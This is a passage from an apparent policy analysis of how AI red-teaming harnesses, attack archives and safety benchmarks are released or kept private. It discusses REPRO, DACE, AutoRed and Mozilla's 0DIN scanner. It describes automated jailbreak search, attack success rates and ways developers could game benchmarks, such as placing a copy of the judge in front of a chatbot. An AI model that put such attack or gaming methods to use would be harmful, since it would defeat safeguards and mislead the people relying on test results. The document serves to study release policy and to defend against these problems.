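Yu and colleagues built DACE to make language models more resistant to attack. It trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other and archives the successful attacks. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe a harness that finds attacks by repeatedly changing and combining earlier ones. AutoRed, by Diao and colleagues, writes new adversarial prompts and keeps those predicted to work on several models.

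The fourth release is a commercial product with a free version. Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty that pays researchers who find new ways to manipulate AI systems. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces the public release of the team's scanner, a harness that tests chatbots and other systems that accept prompts.

| Release | Harness code | Attacker model | Attack archive or prompts | Condition for restricted material | Stated reason |
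|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACE (Yu and colleagues) | Public | Trained for the project, withheld | Cleaned version public, full version gated | Agreement not to misuse it | Training produces better and more varied attacks, which people could misuse |
| REPRO (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | Public, with seed prompts | Existing open-weight model | Full set withheld | Request from a company whose model they tested | The test requests and techniques were already public, and the tool should do more good than harm |
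| AutoRed (Diao and colleagues) | Promised | Existing model | Two filtered datasets, promised | Agreement to a responsible use policy | People could misuse the data, which is for academic research |
| 0DIN scanner (Mozilla) | Public | None mentioned | 185 attacks public, nearly 500 undisclosed | Paid subscription | Open tools make the internet healthier, and customers get early warning |

All four teams publish their harness code or promise to, which fits the earlier finding that most of this code is ordinary testing software. Mozilla built its scanner on garak, the open-source harness described earlier, and added a graphical interface, scheduled scans, comparisons between models, and reports. Mozilla's use of garak shows that open code can support a closed collection of attacks, since anyone can take a public harness, add private prompts, and sell access to them.

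The teams differ much more in what they publish about the attacks. Even the most cautious of the four is more open than FAR.AI, which kept its toolkit private.

Four releases are too few to show what is normal. The developers also explained their policy in all four, so the sample excludes teams that upload everything without comment or never mention what they held back.

### Code that can rebuild a withheld archive

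Alotaibi and Ahmed withhold the full set of attacks they discovered but publish nearly everything they used to find them. They release the search program, the seed prompts, the judge's settings and a library of 58 techniques under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the software freely. The attacker model, a compressed version of the small, already public language model Mistral-7B, runs on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

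The harness succeeded on every request it tried against 36 models from 11 families, according to its own judge. In the 211 cases that Alotaibi and Ahmed logged in detail, the median number of queries to the target was 24. Many of the models were old, and a commercial product may have extra classifiers that these tests didn't include. But the harness is cheap to run, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say that engineers without specialist training can operate it. They also point out that users can generate their own attack collections with the published code.

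Withholding the archive may still slow a new user down. REPRO's archive stores attacks that worked on earlier requests and supplies up to 8 of the first 24 attempts in later searches. More than half of the logged searches succeeded within those 24 attempts. Someone who downloads the code has to build an archive from scratch. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that they didn't measure how REPRO performs across the 36 models without the archive, so their results don't show how long withholding it would delay an attacker.

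The rest of the release may reduce that protection further. The paper ranks the techniques that worked best against each family of models, which is the kind of information FAR.AI hid. Alotaibi and Ahmed promise to withhold the full archive of attacks, but the paper includes one complete successful attack, and they say the published files contain full records of how several attacks developed.

Yu and colleagues instead withhold their attacker, a language model they trained first on examples of rewritten prompts and then by rewarding it for successful and varied attacks. Anyone who wants a similar attacker has to repeat the training, which Yu and colleagues did on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors. A university laboratory or a small company could rent such a machine.

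How hard this is to repeat depends on whether the attacker's training code is public. The paper's appendix lists "training code" among the public items, but its checklist answer mentions only the defender's. A competent engineer could probably train a replacement using the attacker's code. If that code isn't public, the engineer would have to write it from the paper's detailed description, which would be slower but feasible.

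Withholding the weights therefore does little to stop a well-equipped team. It does stop people who can run a finished model but couldn't train one, and Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about skill suggests that a convenient release helps these people most. REPRO gives them a working attack generator that they don't have to train. Alotaibi and Ahmed withhold more of their archive than Yu and colleagues do, but an unskilled attacker probably gains more from Alotaibi and Ahmed's release.

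This comparison also shows that a rule like "publish the code but not the attacker model" doesn't suit every system. It works for DACE because much of the attacker's skill is in the model's weights. In REPRO, most of the skill seems to be in the search program and the library of techniques. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 24 billion, which suggests that the model contributes less. An owner who applied the rule to REPRO would withhold a publicly available model and publish the search program and library.

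### What cleaning an archive removes

Yu and colleagues sort the attacks in their archive into 120 categories, which combine 12 subjects with 10 styles of attack, and reward the attacker for filling the emptier ones. After 100 training steps, the archive already covered 89 per cent of the categories.

The archive also includes an estimate of how likely each attack is to work again. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, the estimate is:

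(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

The estimate for a new attack with one success starts at 0.67. It falls to 0.5 if the attack fails when the system tries it again, and to 0.4 after a second failure. The system normally removes an attack once its estimate is below 0.45 and it has had more than two trials. Old results also count slightly less each round, but that doesn't change the outcome here. Attacks that stay in the archive for long have therefore kept working against a model that was learning to resist them. This makes the archive useful for training a defender, and would make it useful to an attacker too.

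Yu and colleagues say they removed "operational details" from the public version but kept the structure of the attacks. Removing those details makes sense if the main danger is the subject matter, such as instructions for making a weapon, but it offers much less protection if the danger is the technique, because an attacker already knows what they want to ask for and mainly needs a way of asking that works.

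The invented non-profit would have the same difficulty with its archive of scam messages. It could remove the bank names, telephone numbers and links so that the messages no longer trick anyone. But if their wording got them past the classifier, a scammer could insert a new link and use them the same day. If the non-profit also changed the wording, the messages might no longer get past the classifier, but then they would be of little use for training or testing.

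The non-profit can check this before publishing. It could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the originals to fill in the gaps in the cleaned messages, then run the results through the classifier. If 80 of 100 originals got past the classifier and 75 of the restored ones do too, the cleaning has removed almost none of the danger. If only 5 get past, the cleaned set is much safer but less useful to defenders. Yu and colleagues' statement on safeguards includes no results from such a test, so it is hard to judge how much protection their cleaning provides.

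Diao and colleagues say they filtered their datasets to exclude "unsafe, highly sensitive, or illegal content". But they chose prompts that were likely to make models give unsafe answers, so removing everything unsafe would leave very little. They presumably mean that they removed the worst subjects, which would be sensible but would leave the same problem with technique.

Such a release could affect models well beyond those the prompts were written for. Diao and colleagues developed their prompts using six fairly small open models, then tried them on eight larger ones. The 820 prompts in the harder set got an unsafe answer between 44 and 84 per cent of the time, as judged by Llama Guard 2, an older open classifier. Human-written prompts from four public collections succeeded less than 8 per cent of the time. The larger models date from 2024, so these rates are probably a poor guide to current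 ones. But the attacks carried over from small open models to large commercial ones, and that result is still relevant because it means a team can create a risky dataset without using the systems it puts at risk.

### What withheld attacks cost defenders and reviewers

Diao and colleagues also measured how much the same prompts could help a defender. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from their easier set, each paired with a refusal, and 7,000 ordinary instructions. The success rate of the harder AutoRed prompts fell from 70.4 to 0.4 per cent. The model's score on a test of general ability fell slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0.

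The first result is less impressive than it looks because the training and test prompts came from the same system and had a similar style. In a fairer test using attacks from other systems, the success rate of one set fell from 44.6 to 19.4 per cent, while that of another rose from 2.6 to 3.7 per cent. An attack dataset can therefore protect against some attacks it doesn't contain, but a developer can't count on it.

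This benefit is the main argument for sharing an archive with developers who have no red team. It also makes it important who receives the archive. Yu and colleagues publish the weights of their hardened defender, so people who use that model get the protection immediately. A developer with a different model has to train it separately and would probably want the full archive. Alotaibi and Ahmed promise their attacks to any company whose model they tested. A small developer whose model wasn't among the 36 isn't covered, even if the same attacks would work on it.

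Withholding attacks also makes published results harder to check. For example, REPRO reports a perfect success rate, but its search stops working on a request as soon as the judge accepts an attack as successful. If the judge mistakes a refusal or a useless answer for a success, the search never returns to that request, and the error counts toward the final score.

Even a fairly accurate judge can make many errors this way because it has so many chances. FAR.AI's judge counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. If a judge with that error rate examined 24 failed attempts, and its errors were independent, the chance that it would accept at least one of them would be:

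1 − 0.977^24 ≈ 0.43

So it could report a success for 43 per cent of the requests even if none of the attacks worked. REPRO's judge may be much better than this. In a check of 365 replies, it was usually stricter than two other models when they disagreed. But the replies came from only five of the 36 targets, and agreement was weakest on one of the newer models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this weakness and say the most valuable next step would be for an independent judge and human readers to examine a sample of the successful attacks. Outsiders can't do this with the original attacks because Alotaibi and Ahmed withhold most of them. Outsiders can rerun the code and judge the new attacks, but these may differ from the originals because the search is partly random and companies may have changed their models. Alotaibi and Ahmed could solve much of this problem by giving the full archive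 to one or two independent laboratories, which would check a sample and publish only the error rate.

The DACE release creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. Outsiders can test the published defender to check whether it resists attacks as well as Yu and colleagues claim. This is useful because Yu and colleagues warn that some of their near-zero attack success rates depend on the judge. Qwen3Guard, the public safety classifier that scored attacks during training, also scored those tests, and other judges found more successful attacks. But outsiders can't directly check the claims about the attacker, such as how well it works against other models. They would have to train their own attacker, and a difference in results might come from the new training run rather than an error in the paper.

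### How a gated repository works

Yu and colleagues require people to agree not to misuse their full archive before they can access it, and Diao and colleagues plan to require users to accept a use policy. A common way to set such conditions is a gated repository on Hugging Face, where visitors accept the owner's terms and share their contact details to request the files. The owner can also ask for other information, such as the visitor's employer and intended use.

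Access then depends on the repository's approval setting. With automatic approval, the visitor can download the files immediately, while manual approval requires the owner to read each request and accept or reject it. A repository labeled "gated" may therefore be open to anyone who clicks a button.

Manual approval depends on how well the owner checks applicants. An applicant can invent a research project and register with a new email address. The owner can ask for a university address or a supervisor's name, but this favours people with institutional affiliations, as identity checks on hosted services do. In their statement, Yu and colleagues don't specify who qualifies for the full archive, who decides or how long a decision takes. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a clearer condition, since it is usually obvious whether a company's model appears in the paper, but they don't promise to reply by a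 particular date.

Because approved users keep their copies, each of them is another possible source of a leak, and the risks add up quickly. Suppose the non-profit gives its archive to 200 people and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing it on within a year, by accident or on purpose. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

With 10 recipients, it would be about 5 per cent. If the owner approves nearly everyone, the file will therefore probably become public eventually. Sharing it with only a handful of affected developers gives the owner a reasonable chance of keeping it private for as long as the attacks matter.

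Honest researchers can still use the agreement to check what they may do, and the owner can use it as grounds for a complaint if someone breaks the terms. It works better if the owner can trace a leak. The non-profit could add a few unique, harmless messages to each recipient's copy to make a leaked file traceable. Two recipients could hide the source by comparing their copies and removing the differences, but the added messages might make an ordinary user more careful.

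Restricting access also can't protect material that is available elsewhere. Yu and colleagues took the starting prompts for the main stage of training from WildJailbreak, a dataset that other researchers had already published. Someone without access to the full DACE archive can still get those prompts, but not the rewritten versions or the record of which ones worked. An owner could list the sources of material that is already public and restrict only the new attacks. This would give honest users fewer reasons to apply and leave the owner fewer applications to read.

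It is hard to know how well gates work because owners rarely have a reason to publish figures on them. A short annual record would help if it gave the number of requests, approvals and refusals, the typical waiting time, and any copies the owner found elsewhere. The release statements from Yu and colleagues, Alotaibi and Ahmed, and Mozilla include none of these figures. Without them, outsiders can't distinguish a gate that ignores every request from one that answers within a day, though only the second would help anyone defend a model.

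### Is early access a safety measure or a business model?

Mozilla charges for access to attacks it has not yet published. Its public scanner has an Apache 2.0 licence, like gpt-oss-safeguard. The scanner includes 179 community attacks, which cover 35 kinds of weakness, and six from the bug bounty, all of which had worked on real AI products. Customers of the paid Enterprise edition also get nearly 500 bug bounty attacks before they become public.

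Mozilla presents the release as part of its long commitment to open source. It argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN "marginally stronger" and leave the rest of the internet weaker, and it describes the public attacks as a meaningful portion of what its researchers have found. Of about 685 attacks, 185 are public, or 27 per cent. But if only the six specialty attacks came from the bounty, Mozilla has published about 1 per cent of its bounty collection. The share may be higher, because some of the community attacks may also have come from the bounty.

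There is a reasonable safety argument for the delay. If Mozilla published all 500 attacks at once, anyone could try them before the affected companies had fixed the weaknesses. Customers who receive them early can test their products and add protection. Paying customers also have contracts and billing details, so Mozilla knows more about them than about someone who downloads the free scanner. Subscriptions may also help pay for the bounties. If so, without the paid edition, some of these attacks might have stayed undiscovered or gone to a less scrupulous buyer.

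However, price is a poor way to decide who needs a warning. A large bank can buy the Enterprise edition even if its chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, while a charity that runs a chatbot for teenagers may have far more vulnerable users and no budget. Price also does little to stop a well-funded attacker who can pose as a company. The announcement doesn't mention screening customers, though Mozilla may do so carefully.

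The subscription also gives Mozilla a financial reason to delay publishing attacks. Customers pay partly for undisclosed attacks, which lose most of that value when they move to the free scanner. Mozilla promises to add attacks as the weaknesses are "discovered and disclosed", but gives no deadline. It may well publish them promptly, but without a deadline, outsiders can't distinguish a delay that gives companies time to fix a weakness from one that keeps the paid edition attractive.

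If customers can read and copy the attack prompts, each customer is another possible source of a leak, as with a gated archive. If Mozilla runs the tests and returns only the results, customers could learn that they have a problem without receiving prompts they could use to attack others. The announcement describes the Enterprise edition as a managed service but doesn't specify how much of each attack a customer can see.

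Mozilla already offers something close to the safer version, a free assessment that companies using AI can request. It gives them the success rate of attacks on their system, a breakdown by type and a comparison with leading models. Mozilla doesn't say whether these assessments include the undisclosed attacks. If they do, an organisation without a budget could get much of the warning that paying customers receive.

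The paid edition is clearly a business, and it may also make people safer. Mozilla could make the safety claim much easier to believe with three commitments that would cost it some revenue. It could give each attack free to the developers who can fix the weakness, check who its customers are before showing them any prompts, and move every attack to the public scanner by a fixed date unless publication would still be dangerous. If the non-profit ever sold early access to its own archive, it could adopt the same terms, so that customers would know how long the head start they were paying for would last.

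## Does keeping a test suite private make its results more trustworthy?

Some prompts are worth keeping secret even if they would never help an attacker. A test suite is meant to measure how a safeguard handles text it hasn't seen before. Once the prompts are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may only show that the safeguard has memorized the test. A growing number of benchmark bodies therefore hide their prompts, which makes scores a better guide to performance on new text but much harder for anyone else to check.

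### How a public test suite loses its value

Contamination happens when test prompts enter a system's training data. Developers collect much of that data from websites and public datasets, and a popular test suite is likely to appear in both. According to MLCommons, many developers have policies against training on test data but struggle to keep it out of such large collections.

A developer can also inflate a score without training on the test prompts. Suppose the invented non-profit trains 20 versions of its scam classifier, each of which would catch 90 per cent of scams in the long run. If it tests them all on the same 1,000 public prompts and reports only the best result, luck alone will raise the reported score to about 91.8 per cent. With only 100 prompts, the best score would be about 95 per cent. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong,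 Wang and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and published only the strongest.

Truong and colleagues also mention an early example of apparent contamination. In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. If the old and new problems were equally hard, the probability that all ten successes would be on old problems by chance is about 1 in 185,000. But GPT-4 is a general model, so this doesn't show how much contamination affects classifiers.

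Young's study of guard models, described earlier, is more relevant. The Qwen3Guard model lost far more accuracy on new prompts than Granite Guardian did, so its training probably suited the public prompts. We can't tell from the scores whether it memorised the benchmarks or trained on many prompts in the same style. For a forum this hardly matters, because in either case the model would do much worse on new messages than its public score suggests.

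A developer can measure this gap for its own classifier. Say the non-profit's classifier catches 95 per cent of 1,000 public scam prompts and 80 per cent of 1,000 private ones. The gap is 15 points, and its margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is:

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028

The margin of error is 2.8 points, so the true gap probably lies between 12.2 and 17.8 points. Luck in the choice of prompts is a poor explanation for a gap that large. With 100 prompts in each set, the margin would be 8.9 points.

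The private prompts might be harder, though. To check, the non-profit could run both sets through a classifier trained before the public prompts appeared. If that classifier catches 85 per cent of the public prompts and 78 per cent of the private ones, about 7 points of the gap probably come from difficulty. Exposure to the public prompts may explain the other 8 points, plus or minus about 4.4.

### How AILuminate divides its prompts

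AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, tests whole chatbots, but its design would also suit a classifier. Three suppliers wrote most of its prompts, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025), and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 from them at random. Each set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. Developers practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for official grading. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and MLCommons provides the rest on request.

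MLCommons divided the prompts at random, so the two sets should be about equally hard. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of the practice prompts and 2 per cent of the official ones, the 1-point gap has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. Such a gap would be good evidence that the developer had tuned the chatbot to the practice set.

The comparison could still miss some tuning. MLCommons let suppliers write several variants of a prompt, as long as they weren't essentially the same. If variants of one prompt ended up in both sets, a model trained on the practice set would also do better on the official one. A benchmark body can avoid this by keeping all the variants of a prompt in the same set.

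MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Judge | Where it runs | Result publishable under MLCommons' name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open model, such as Llama Guard | Offline | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, practice set | Open model | Offline | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, practice set | MLCommons' private judge | Online | No |
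| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private judge | Online | Yes |

The same page describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, but Ghosh and colleagues place them in the practice set, as did MLCommons when it announced their release. The second account is more plausible because MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret to stop developers from training on them.

Even a small leak from the official set could change a grade. MLCommons grades a chatbot by dividing its share of harmful answers by that of a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. A chatbot gets Very Good if the ratio is 0.5 or less, and Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5. If the reference gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a chatbot with 228 harmful answers out of 12,000 gets Good. To reach Very Good, its developer has to fix 108 answers, less than 1 per cent of the test.

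### Why the official judge is secret too

MLCommons also withholds the details of its official judge, a group made up of open guard models that MLCommons trained further for the benchmark and general models with special instructions. Ghosh and colleagues leave out the exact models, the training data and the rule for combining the models' verdicts. They explain that a developer could otherwise use the judge as a guard model and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

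Suppose a chatbot gives 300 harmful answers to the official prompts, and the judge flags 240 of them. If the developer puts a copy of the judge behind the chatbot and blocks every answer it flags, the official judge will flag nothing, and the chatbot will score 0 per cent and get the top grade, Excellent. But it will still give the 60 harmful answers that the judge missed, a rate of 0.5 per cent, which is five times the limit for that grade.

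An owner may therefore have a good reason to withhold a classifier used as an official judge, even if it would publish the same classifier as a moderation tool. If a benchmark body wanted to use the non-profit's classifier as a judge, the non-profit could publish one version for forums and train another for the benchmark. The two versions would have to make different mistakes, because otherwise a developer could substitute the public one for the private one. MLCommons expects its offline practice test to give broadly the same results as the official one, but similar totals don't show whether the two judges miss the same answers.

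The online practice test could also leak information about the private judge, because it applies the judge to a developer's own answers. If it returns a label for each answer, one run gives the developer up to 12,000 examples for training an imitation of the judge. Returning only a total for each hazard category would reveal much less.

Keeping the judge secret is a problem because its mistakes are the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed. They designed the judge to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it often flags harmless ones. The reference models are subject to the same bias, which partly protects the grades. But if the judge wrongly flags one chatbot's answers unusually often because of their style, that chatbot's developer can't examine the judge to prove it. MLCommons could reduce this problem by letting an outside group label a sample of answers and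 publish the judge's error rates.

### BenchRisk and the replacement of old prompts

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) presents BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks. It lists ways a benchmark could lead someone to a false conclusion about a language model and scores the severity of each. A benchmark gets credit for precautions that make these failures less likely or less severe.

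MLCommons reports that BenchRisk covers 57 failure modes and has rated 26 benchmarks. The median benchmark scored 5 out of 100 for longevity, or how well it stays informative over time. AILuminate scored 75 for longevity and had the highest overall score.

The difference is large, but BenchRisk rates precautions and doesn't check whether any prompts have leaked. It assumes that benchmark bodies describe their programmes faithfully, so a benchmark could still earn credit for a broken promise of secrecy. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but MLCommons owns the benchmark that ranked first and says it is designing new prompt metrics to prevent the failures on BenchRisk's list. That is a sensible use of the list, but it means that a high score partly reflects how closely MLCommons follows BenchRisk's criteria for a good benchmark.

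MLCommons expects AILuminate to become less useful over time too. In 2026 it began building a system that replaces prompts when their measured performance declines, instead of on fixed dates. The system draws on item response theory, which exam boards use for tests such as the SAT, the American college admissions test. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a system with ability θ passes a prompt is:

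P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates weak systems from strong ones. If a = 2 and b = 0, a weak system with θ = −1 gives a safe answer 12 per cent of the time, and a strong one with θ = 1 does so 88 per cent of the time. If the prompt leaks and every system learns to pass it, the prompt no longer separates them. MLCommons can then replace it with a reserve prompt. After each change, the prompt-management system recalculates the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and generates orders for new prompts to fill any gaps.

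A prompt also stops separating systems when they all improve. To tell real improvement from memorisation, MLCommons can test the systems on reserve prompts that no provider has seen. Systems that have improved should do well on these too, while systems that memorised the old prompts should do worse.

Replacing prompts also makes scores harder to compare across years. A benchmark body can reuse some prompts from one year to the next to allow comparison, but providers will have had the most chances to record those prompts.

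The new system will also accept prompts from more people, including volunteers from MLCommons' member organisations and authenticated members of the public. This should make the prompts more varied, but each contributor will know part of the secret test. Some volunteers may also work for companies whose chatbots MLCommons grades. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, so it could exclude a company's own contributions when grading that company's chatbot.

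### Private content with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose that benchmark bodies keep a test's content private and make its design public. They define content as the prompts, the answer key, the rule for judging answers and the method of turning them into a score. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. AILuminate's judge is content under this definition, so their proposal supports keeping it secret.

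The argument for keeping test content private comes from economic models of incentives, in which the benchmark body sets the test first and the developer then decides where to direct its effort. If a non-profit publishes its 1,000 test prompts, a developer can fix its classifier's errors on those prompts and get a perfect score. If the prompts are a secret random sample from 50,000 possible ones, fixing errors on any 1,000 of the 50,000 raises the expected score by at most 2 percentage points, unless the fixes also help with other prompts. The developer then gains more by improving the classifier in general.

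Truong and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Braverman and Garg, who studied people who can spend resources to change themselves and pass a classifier. In their model, the most efficient classifier must include some randomness. A hidden test set that changes has a similar effect, because the developer can't know exactly what score a given system will get. In a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer announces two possible ways of weighting a worker's results and picks one at random, so the worker has to spread effort across several tasks. The random scheme can beat any transparent one if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks suit them.

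In the models, secrecy is better mainly when developers would otherwise game the test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can be better if developers respond by making real improvements. For a classifier, gaming and real improvement can be hard to separate. A small developer that trains on public scam prompts spoils them as a test, but its classifier may also catch more real scams. This is a good reason to publish a separate practice set, though MLCommons discourages people from training directly on its public prompts.

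Truong and colleagues model their proposal on the SAT. The College Board keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, publishes nearly everything, including prompts and models' answers, so outsiders can check its results, but developers can also train on the published material.

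A benchmark body can also hide too much. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework for voluntary tests of advanced AI models. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that the public won't know the criteria, the evaluators or the companies involved, and argues that narrow restrictions could protect the dangerous details. This criticism is convincing because knowing how the framework defines "covered model" wouldn't help a developer get a better score.

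Truong and colleagues would keep the scoring thresholds private too, whereas AILuminate publishes its grade boundaries. Publishing them seems better, because a company choosing a chatbot needs to know what "Good" means, and a developer that knows the boundary still has to pass prompts it hasn't seen. The non-profit could follow AILuminate by publishing its definition of a scam, how it collected the prompts, how many there are of each type, its judge's error rates and a few dozen examples.

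### What secrecy prevents outsiders from checking

Even if the design of a private test is published, outsiders can't rerun the test or check its prompts for mistakes. If the non-profit mislabelled 30 of its 1,000 private prompts, a perfect classifier would score 97 per cent, and nobody outside the organisation could find out why. If the suite were public, a reader might notice the errors in an afternoon.

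The question matters most when a company tests its own product. Lakera, which sells the classifier Lakera Guard, created the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), a benchmark for detecting text meant to take control of an AI system. PINT has 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, harmless text that resembles attacks, ordinary chats and long documents. The code is public under the MIT licence, but Lakera keeps the inputs private to stop developers from training on them. Lakera also promises never to train Lakera Guard "directly" on any of them.

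Lakera may well keep this promise, but customers can't easily check. The word "directly" also leaves room for an advantage. Some of the test inputs come from Lakera's own database of attacks, and if the company trains Lakera Guard on other attacks from that database, the training data will be similar to the test. Truong and colleagues raise a related concern about Scale AI, which runs a private leaderboard and also sells training data to AI developers.

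Researchers who would benefit from PINT's inputs can ask Lakera for access. A stronger remedy would be to let an outside laboratory choose new inputs, run the test on several companies' classifiers and publish all the results. Waibl and colleagues' comparison revealed Lakera Guard's many false positives, which shows how useful outside prompts can be.

Keeping a test private also doesn't prevent selective reporting. If a company can take a private test ten times and publish only the best result, luck raises its score just as it would on a public test. MLCommons says developers "can" publish official results, which doesn't commit them to publishing bad ones. A benchmark body could require companies to agree to publication before they see their scores.

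A private test is often exposed to the company it tests, because testing a hosted system requires sending it the prompts, which the provider can record. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes leaks a greater danger than in school exams, where students can remember only a few questions. MLCommons' agreed testing channels may also make its prompts easier to identify. Scale AI tries to limit the problem by blocking models that may already have seen its prompts.

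Testers can download an open-weight classifier and run a private test suite on their own machine, so the developer never sees the prompts. Because the prompts stay secret, testers can reuse the suite on other classifiers without it becoming less reliable. This benefit of publishing weights is separate from finding flaws in them.

### A fixed test and an attacker who adapts

A fixed test suite, private or public, measures how a safeguard handles a particular set of prompts, but an attacker can keep trying new ones. If the non-profit's classifier catches 99 per cent of its private scam prompts, a scammer who sends 300 similar messages has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. A scammer who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts.

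AILuminate's prompts represent two kinds of user. One asks for harmful content plainly, and the other knows simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither changes tactics in response to the chatbot's answers. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert who did would get unsafe answers substantially more often.

Their paper includes a pilot study by PRISM Eval, a company that built a tool for improving attack prompts against a particular model. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of improvement. This result is preliminary and comes from the tool's developer, but it suggests that a fixed test could greatly underestimate an adaptive attacker. PRISM Eval also found that techniques which worked on one system were often less effective on others, so no fixed list is likely to contain the worst attacks for every system.

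MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which measures how much a system's performance falls when it faces adversarial prompts. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of ordinary test prompts and 20 per cent of adversarial ones, the fall is 18 percentage points. This is more informative than the 2 per cent figure alone, but the attacks are prepared in advance, so they can't exploit weaknesses that a system reveals in its answers.

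In an adaptive test, the harness includes an attacker model that rewrites its prompts after each failure. To make scores comparable, the tester can give the attacker the same number of attempts against every system and report how often it succeeds. Prompt leaks matter less because each run produces new prompts. But if the attacker model is public, developers can train against it until their systems resist that attacker and few others, so keeping it private may still be useful.

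A benchmark body could run both a fixed test, to compare systems on ordinary misuse, and an adaptive one, to estimate how long a determined attacker would need to succeed. A good score on the fixed test isn't evidence of how a system would do on the adaptive one. MLCommons warns that a model that does well on its benchmark isn't necessarily safe, because the test may have missed the model's critical weaknesses.

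### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests in which the testers hid their prompts from the company and the company hid its model's weights from the testers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside testers previously relied on contracts and on arrangements under which Google didn't log their prompts. The new method adds technical protection to those promises.

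OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an outside evaluator, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons in one, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts in the other. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that let each side submit private material, approve the code and start the run.

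The tests ran in enclaves, areas of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a separate research prototype, shows how enclaves can make a benchmark result verifiable. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the prompts into an enclave. After the test, the system produces cryptographic evidence of what ran there and posts it with the result in a public register, where users can check it.

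Google's 2026 pilot hid Gemini's weights from the testers and hid the prompts and answers from Google DeepMind. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried PySyft together in 2024, but only with GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, both of which were public. According to OpenMined, Google's pilot was therefore the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

The participants still had to trust the chips, among other things. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), which describes private chats with a model in a similar enclave, jokes about having to trust the heads of the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD. The researchers ran their demonstration on Microsoft's cloud and admit that they also had to trust Microsoft, because part of the software was closed. Google's pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the company whose model was being tested also operated the computers. An enclave should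 stop the operator from reading the prompts, but a sceptical tester would probably prefer a cloud that neither side runs. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind enclaves are acceptable.

Both sides need to inspect the code that runs in the enclave before they approve it. A malicious or badly written test program could include pieces of the model's weights in its output, or copy some of the prompts into a file that the developer can read. The testers also need evidence that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, since a company could in principle submit a more cautious version.

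The participants already had ties to one another. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists AVERI among the organisations in its working group, OpenMined thanks Google for early funding, and the AILuminate paper lists the president of MLCommons, Peter Mattson, as a Google employee. These ties don't weaken the encryption, but they mean the pilot tested the method among organisations already willing to cooperate. Isaac and colleagues' announcement gives no scores and refers readers to a technical report for the findings.

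A neutral body can also hold both the private test and the private model. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on hidden datasets, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Data owners submit tests, developers submit models, and NIST promises to keep the data out of model training. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a classifier's owner would need a similar service for moderation.

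| How the test runs | Who can see the prompts | Who can see the weights | What the participants have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester sends prompts to a hosted system | Tester and developer | Developer | The developer's promise not to use the prompts |
| Developer gives the tester a private copy | Tester | Tester and developer | The tester's promise to protect the copy |
| Tester downloads open weights | Tester | Everyone | That the public version matches the one in use |
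| Neutral body runs the test | Tester and neutral body | Developer and neutral body | The neutral body |
| Test runs in an enclave | Tester | Developer | The chips, the cloud software and the approved code |

A tester who downloads an open-weight classifier can keep the prompts secret without asking the developer to reveal anything new, so OpenMined goes too far when it writes that every earlier AI evaluation required either the tester or the company to risk its private material. Enclaves are most useful when the weights are private too, as with Anthropic's classifiers.

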